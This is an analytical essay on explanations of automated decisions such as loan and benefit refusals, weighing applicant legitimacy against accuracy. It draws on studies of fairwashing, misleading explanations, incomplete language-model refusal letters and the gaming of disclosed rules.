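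## Where the two goals conflict

A lender that wants refused applicants to accept its decisions could write them a more convincing letter without showing them any evidence. If the letter persuades people that a mistaken refusal was right, the lender will seem more legitimate and its mistakes will go uncorrected.

A single step, such as letting the loan applicant send in her receipt, often serves both goals. The goals conflict when the lender can please people without informing them, or can inform them only by giving up some accuracy.

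### Convincing explanations of an unfair model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how easily an explanation can hide a bad model. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should and should not use to predict whether a defendant is safe to release on bail. Past time in jail and missed court dates topped the list of facts to use, while race and gender topped the list of facts to avoid. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but ignored time in jail and missed court dates.

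Next, 41 of the students saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations of them. Each student said whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

| What the students saw | How often it matches the model's decisions | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail and missed dates | 98.9% | 10% |
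| An explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with jail and missed dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanation people trusted most omits facts the model used and includes facts it did not use. Each group had only about ten people, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to be due to chance.

An explanation can match a model's decisions this closely and still be wrong, because other facts about people tend to correlate with their race and gender. Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone in one ethnic group, and that everyone in the group borrows from small firms while nobody outside it does. The lender could then write that it refuses people who borrow from small firms, which would match every decision the model makes but would not be faithful.

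Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* that a company could produce such explanations automatically. They define "fairwashing" as giving the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Their program searches for short lists of if-then rules that mostly agree with an unfair model but look fairer. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable results.

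A model that predicts people's incomes had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The program found rules that agreed with the model 90.8% of the time and had a gap of only 5.8 points. For a model that predicts reoffending, the rules had a gap of 8 points, compared with the model's 17, but agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time. Complainants who compared notes would find that the explanation was wrong for about a quarter of them.

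A person who complains alone is easier to fool, because the rules only have to fit her case and look fair among people like her. For each of 2,634 women with an unfavourable income prediction, the program found rules that gave the right result and showed no gap. So the easiest kind of explanation to fake is a personal one, which people tend to take as a sign of respect.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) later found that such rules can also justify decisions the program had not been given, and can transfer to other models. They expect this to make fairwashing hard to detect.

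A company can mislead people without special software by choosing a counterfactual that hides discrimination. In an example from *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), a bank that favours one demographic group could tell a refused applicant only that she would have got the loan with twice her income.

As one remedy, Lakkaraju and Bastani let people explore the model themselves, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six students who did this trusted the model, but six people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

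For auditors, the best remedy is to look at the model itself. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, if auditors rely on explanations produced afterwards. Better tests of explanations may also help. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated a well-known attack that makes a discriminatory model look fair, and its test always scored the correct explanation above the false ones. However, this result covers one known attack, and a company could invent a different one.

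Language models make persuasive explanations easy to produce. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites research from 2025 in which deliberately misleading explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones. Explanations can also mislead unintentionally, as in the experiments on wrong advice.

People are poor judges of whether an explanation helped them. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, when people found the AI's written reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of its answers, and 43.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong. They judged 55.8% of answers correctly when they found the reasoning helpful and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. This is partly because poor reasoning often came with a wrong answer, which made the answer easier to reject. Even so, a lender that chooses its letters by asking applicants which ones they found helpful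 could easily choose letters that don't help them.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It found that, on average, a model's explanation of its answer helps predict what the model would do in related cases. But about 7% of explanations from the most advanced models, and about 15% from small ones, misled every model that used them to make a prediction. If an advanced model wrote a lender's refusal letters and misled at the same rate, 70 of every 1,000 rejected applicants would get a badly misleading explanation.

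### Fewer appeals and fewer corrections

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people and 100 of the refusals are wrong. Anyone can appeal, and the lender corrects every wrong refusal that somebody appeals.

If the lender explains nothing, half of the 1,000 refused applicants appeal, whether or not the refusal was wrong, which leads to 500 appeals and 50 corrections. If it sends a soothing letter that thanks people for applying and assures them that it considered their case with care, only 40% appeal. If it sends an informative letter that lists the figures it used and where they came from, 80 of the 100 people it wrongly refused spot the mistake and appeal. So do 180 of the other 900, who hope for a different answer anyway.

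| Letter | Appeals | Corrections | Wrong refusals that remain | Appeals that could not succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 500 | 50 | 50 | 450 |
| Soothing | 400 | 40 | 60 | 360 |
| Informative | 260 | 80 | 20 | 180 |

Both letters reduce appeals, but the soothing one leaves more mistakes uncorrected than no explanation would, while the informative one leaves fewer. A fall in appeals therefore can't show that an explanation is good. The same is true of the drop in people's intention to appeal after a court explains its ruling, since either kind of explanation could cause it.

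The success rate of appeals is not much better as a measure. It is 10% with no explanation and 10% with the soothing letter, so a manager who watched only that figure would see no harm. (With the informative letter it is 31%.)

The lender could learn more by sending each letter to a random 10,000 of the people it refuses and counting corrections instead of appeals. If people behaved as in the example, it would make 500 corrections with no explanation, 400 with the soothing letter and 800 with the informative one. It could also recheck a random sample of people who did not appeal to estimate how many mistakes remain. It would find about 10 wrong refusals in every 100 after the soothing letter (60 out of 600) and about 3 in every 100 after the informative one (20 out of 740).

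The informative letter spares 270 people a pointless appeal and leads to the correction of 30 more mistakes, and the lender can still write it politely. Someone might defend the soothing letter because it spares 90 people a pointless appeal and denies only 10 people a correction, but those 10 never agreed to that trade-off.

The informative letter depends on people recognising mistakes. They can recognise a wrong figure about themselves, but seldom a wrong prediction. If only 40 of the 100 had spotted a mistake, the lender would have received 220 appeals and made 40 corrections, no more corrections than with the soothing letter.

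A lender has a reason to want the corrections, because each one wins it a customer who will repay. But an insurer that wrongly rejects a claim saves money if the customer accepts the rejection. MacCoun recalls an insurance executive who asked to meet him and another researcher to learn how to make meetings between customers and claims staff more formal, so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

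He also describes a lawsuit in which the lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared she would reject it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and seated her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the settlement. The settlement may have been good, and she may have valued being heard. But the lawyers had fixed the terms before she spoke, and the same staged hearing would have worked just as well for a bad settlement.

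MacCoun worries that authorities can use respect and a chance to speak as an easy way to make people accept unfair results. He compares this to how con artists calm their victims after a swindle so that they go home quietly, which the sociologist Erving Goffman described in a 1952 essay. MacCoun thinks the same wish for voice and dignity that leaves people open to manipulation also lets people with different interests live together, and he doesn't conclude that fair treatment is a trick.

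The experiment in which students could comment on a work goal gives this worry some support. MacCoun reports that students who spoke after the experimenter had announced a final decision had no control over it, but still felt more in control than students who had no say. The researchers warned that people could be misled even more easily if an authority hid that their comments made no difference.

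He suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it actually does. For the lender, this would mean asking applicants how likely an appeal is to change a wrong decision, then checking how often appeals do. If people who receive the soothing letter think the lender has already caught its mistakes, and it has not, their acceptance rests on a false belief. The test is practical because it doesn't require agreeing first on what a fair outcome would be.

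### What auditors and applicants need to know

An auditor who wants to know whether the lender's system works needs the formula, the source of every figure, the repayment histories, the error rates for each group and a list of exceptions. The applicant needs only the parts that are about her own case, in words she can follow. If the lender sends her everything, she may not notice that the debt figure on page 30 is wrong.

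A short explanation can fail the applicant as well as the auditor, although it seems that the lender should give the applicant a short explanation and the auditor a complete one. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a home it could live in, and either fact rules it out. A language model explained the refusal by citing the assets. That explanation is true and brief, but if the family spends its savings to get below the limit and applies again, it will be refused again because of the home.

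A letter can help only if it cites at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal. The family was refused for two such reasons, its assets and its home, so the letter must mention both. If both rules exempted people with a medical certificate, the lack of one would be part of both reasons, and a letter that mentioned only that could be enough.

Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, covering computer access, food aid, student aid and public housing. In six of the seven, when several reasons for refusal applied, citing only one almost never gave people a way to succeed. The study counted an explanation as useful if changing the facts it cited could reverse the refusal. When more than one reason might apply, the most advanced models gave useful explanations 92% to 99% of the time, and the smallest 23% to 70%. But the most advanced models averaged only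 84% when there were four or more reasons.

The length limit affected how useful the explanations were more than the intended reader did. By default, the models wrote a note of two to four sentences for an audit log. Most of the small models gave more useful explanations when they wrote to the applicant without a length limit. In three models that Arunkumar V examined more closely, writing to the applicant made little difference under the same length limit. Removing the limit then raised the share of useful explanations by 10 to 25 percentage points.

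Asking for every reason also helped, but the small models then cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and more of them were irrelevant. Results were best when a program worked out the reasons from the rules and gave them to the language model to put into words. Three models given every reason this way wrote useful explanations 95% of the time on average. A letter written this way can be short and still include everything that would get the family refused again.

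Scores are harder to summarise than rules. American lenders must list the principal reasons when they refuse a loan. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows how a notice with two reasons can point an applicant away from a mistake. In its example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to a risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. A common feature attribution method splits those 4 points equally between them.

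| Factor | Points the method assigns | Fall in the risk score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit checks | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The lender would list missed payments and recent credit checks in the notice, because the method assigns them the most points. The applicant would then have no reason to check whether the lender had recorded her use of credit correctly. But if that figure is wrong, correcting it would lower the score by 4 points, more than improving either listed factor would.

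Ranking factors by the last column can also fail. If a lender applies a single penalty when either of two things is wrong, and both are wrong, fixing only one changes nothing, so neither would be listed. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that solves both problems. The simplest remedy is probably to send the applicant the figures for all four factors along with the two reasons.

Auditors have a similar difficulty, because tests of faithfulness can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One kind of test keeps only the facts in the explanation and checks whether the system still gives the same answer. In the housing case, the letter about assets passes this test, because the assets alone rule the family out. Another kind removes those facts and checks whether the answer changes. The letter fails this one,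 because the home still rules the family out. An auditor who cares whether people can act on a letter should use the second test, or both.

### Rules that people can exploit

Someone who cares about procedural legitimacy has good reason to want public rules. But people who know the rules can exploit them, which makes decisions less accurate.

Suppose a lender approves 400 people and 40 of them default. That 10% default rate is the highest it will accept. It then announces that it counts only the debts on its records, and 50 people it would have refused move their debts to small firms that don't report them. The lender approves all 50, and 25 of them default. Now 65 of its 450 borrowers default, or about 14%. To get back to 10%, it has to raise the cut-off and will turn away some honest borrowers who would have repaid.

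Suppose instead that the 50 people read the same announcement and pay off their debts, and only 5 of them default. The default rate stays at 10% (45 out of 450), and 50 more people get a loan. Whether disclosure harms accuracy therefore depends on whether people can improve their score without becoming less likely to default.

A possible remedy is for the lender to rely on facts that are hard to fake, such as debts it has confirmed with other lenders, and publish how it uses them. It may still need to keep some fraud checks secret. Many people choose accuracy over interpretability, so they might accept a few secret checks for better decisions. But a secret check can also flag an honest person, who then can't dispute it, so someone independent would need to see the check and have the power to overrule it.

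For Arunkumar V, the right balance depends on the system. Listing every reason for blocking someone from a computer network can help an intruder probe its defences. With benefits, the greater danger is giving too few reasons, so that people fix one problem, reapply and lose more time and money when they are refused for another. That seems right for most benefit rules, since a family that really sells its second home to qualify isn't cheating. The study mentions the risk of gaming but doesn't measure how often it happens.

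Organisations also have a motive to exaggerate the danger, because it gives them an excuse to hide rules they would be embarrassed to defend. A lender that claims its rules are open to abuse could be required to convince an auditor, with evidence, that this is true of each rule it wants to keep secret, much as European credit agencies must justify their trade secrets to a court or regulator.

### Separate explanations for separate readers

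Since auditors and applicants need different things, a lender could write an explanation for each. The auditor would get the full material, including any secret checks. The applicant would get something like this: "Our records show that you earn €30,000 and owe €15,000. With a debt of €10,000, we would have approved you. About 30 in 100 past borrowers with your score did not repay. If we have your income or debt wrong, send us proof, and an officer will correct it and decide again."

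This would reduce most of the conflicts. The applicant would get a reason, a chance to check the facts she knows about, and someone to answer her. The auditor could check the weights and error rates without revealing the fraud checks to people who want to cheat.

The lender could abuse this arrangement by giving applicants reasons that don't match its formula. Suppose it tells one applicant in a letter that it refused her because it never lends to people who owe more than €12,000. Her neighbour owes €14,000 but earns €40,000, so his score is 2 × 4 − 3 × 1.4 = 3.8 and he gets his loan. The letter is false, because the formula has no limit on debt. The applicant can't discover this alone, and an audit of only the model would miss it, but an auditor who also reads the letters can find it.

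Letters can also misstate the facts by accident. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models turn feature attributions into letters for people refused credit, a promotion or a place at law school, or sent to remedial classes. The models sometimes made plausible but false statements. These errors tended to be triggered by certain facts about a person, and they were more common in some social groups because those facts were too. When the researchers also revealed a person's sex, race or similar details, the models explained less to some groups that have faced discrimination, or wrote about them more negatively.

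Using a more faithful language model removed the differences in false statements, and withholding people's sex, race and similar facts removed most of the other differences. Neither step alone removed them all. A lender that uses a language model to explain its decisions would need to check whether its letters are equally accurate for everyone, even if its lending model is fair.

A person's letter should therefore be faithful to the auditor's version, and an auditor can test much of this by changing the figures in the letter and running the model again. Language models could help check large numbers of letters, but how well they do this depends on the question they are given. Arunkumar V asked three of them whether the reasons in an explanation were correct. They approved 84% to 89% of explanations and could barely distinguish useful explanations from useless ones. When the question was whether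 acting on the explanation would work, the best model's answers closely matched an exact calculation.

But a letter can mislead by omission even if every sentence is true, as the letter about the family's assets did. Under a stricter standard, the auditor's version should contain nothing that would have made the applicant act differently had she read it. A short or kind letter can meet this standard. The letter about assets doesn't, because the family would have acted differently if it had known about the rule on homes. The bank's letter, which mentions only income, doesn't either, because the applicant would have complained of discrimination.

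Secret fraud checks will sometimes violate this standard. The lender could then at least write that it has withheld one of its reasons, and name the independent reviewer who has seen that reason and can reverse the decision.

Some applicants will still object that the auditor gets the full explanation while they get a summary. The lender can answer most of this objection by letting anyone request the full version, except for the fraud checks and other people's data. Few applicants would read it, but a lawyer or debt adviser could, so the lender would have to expect that someone might compare it with the summary.
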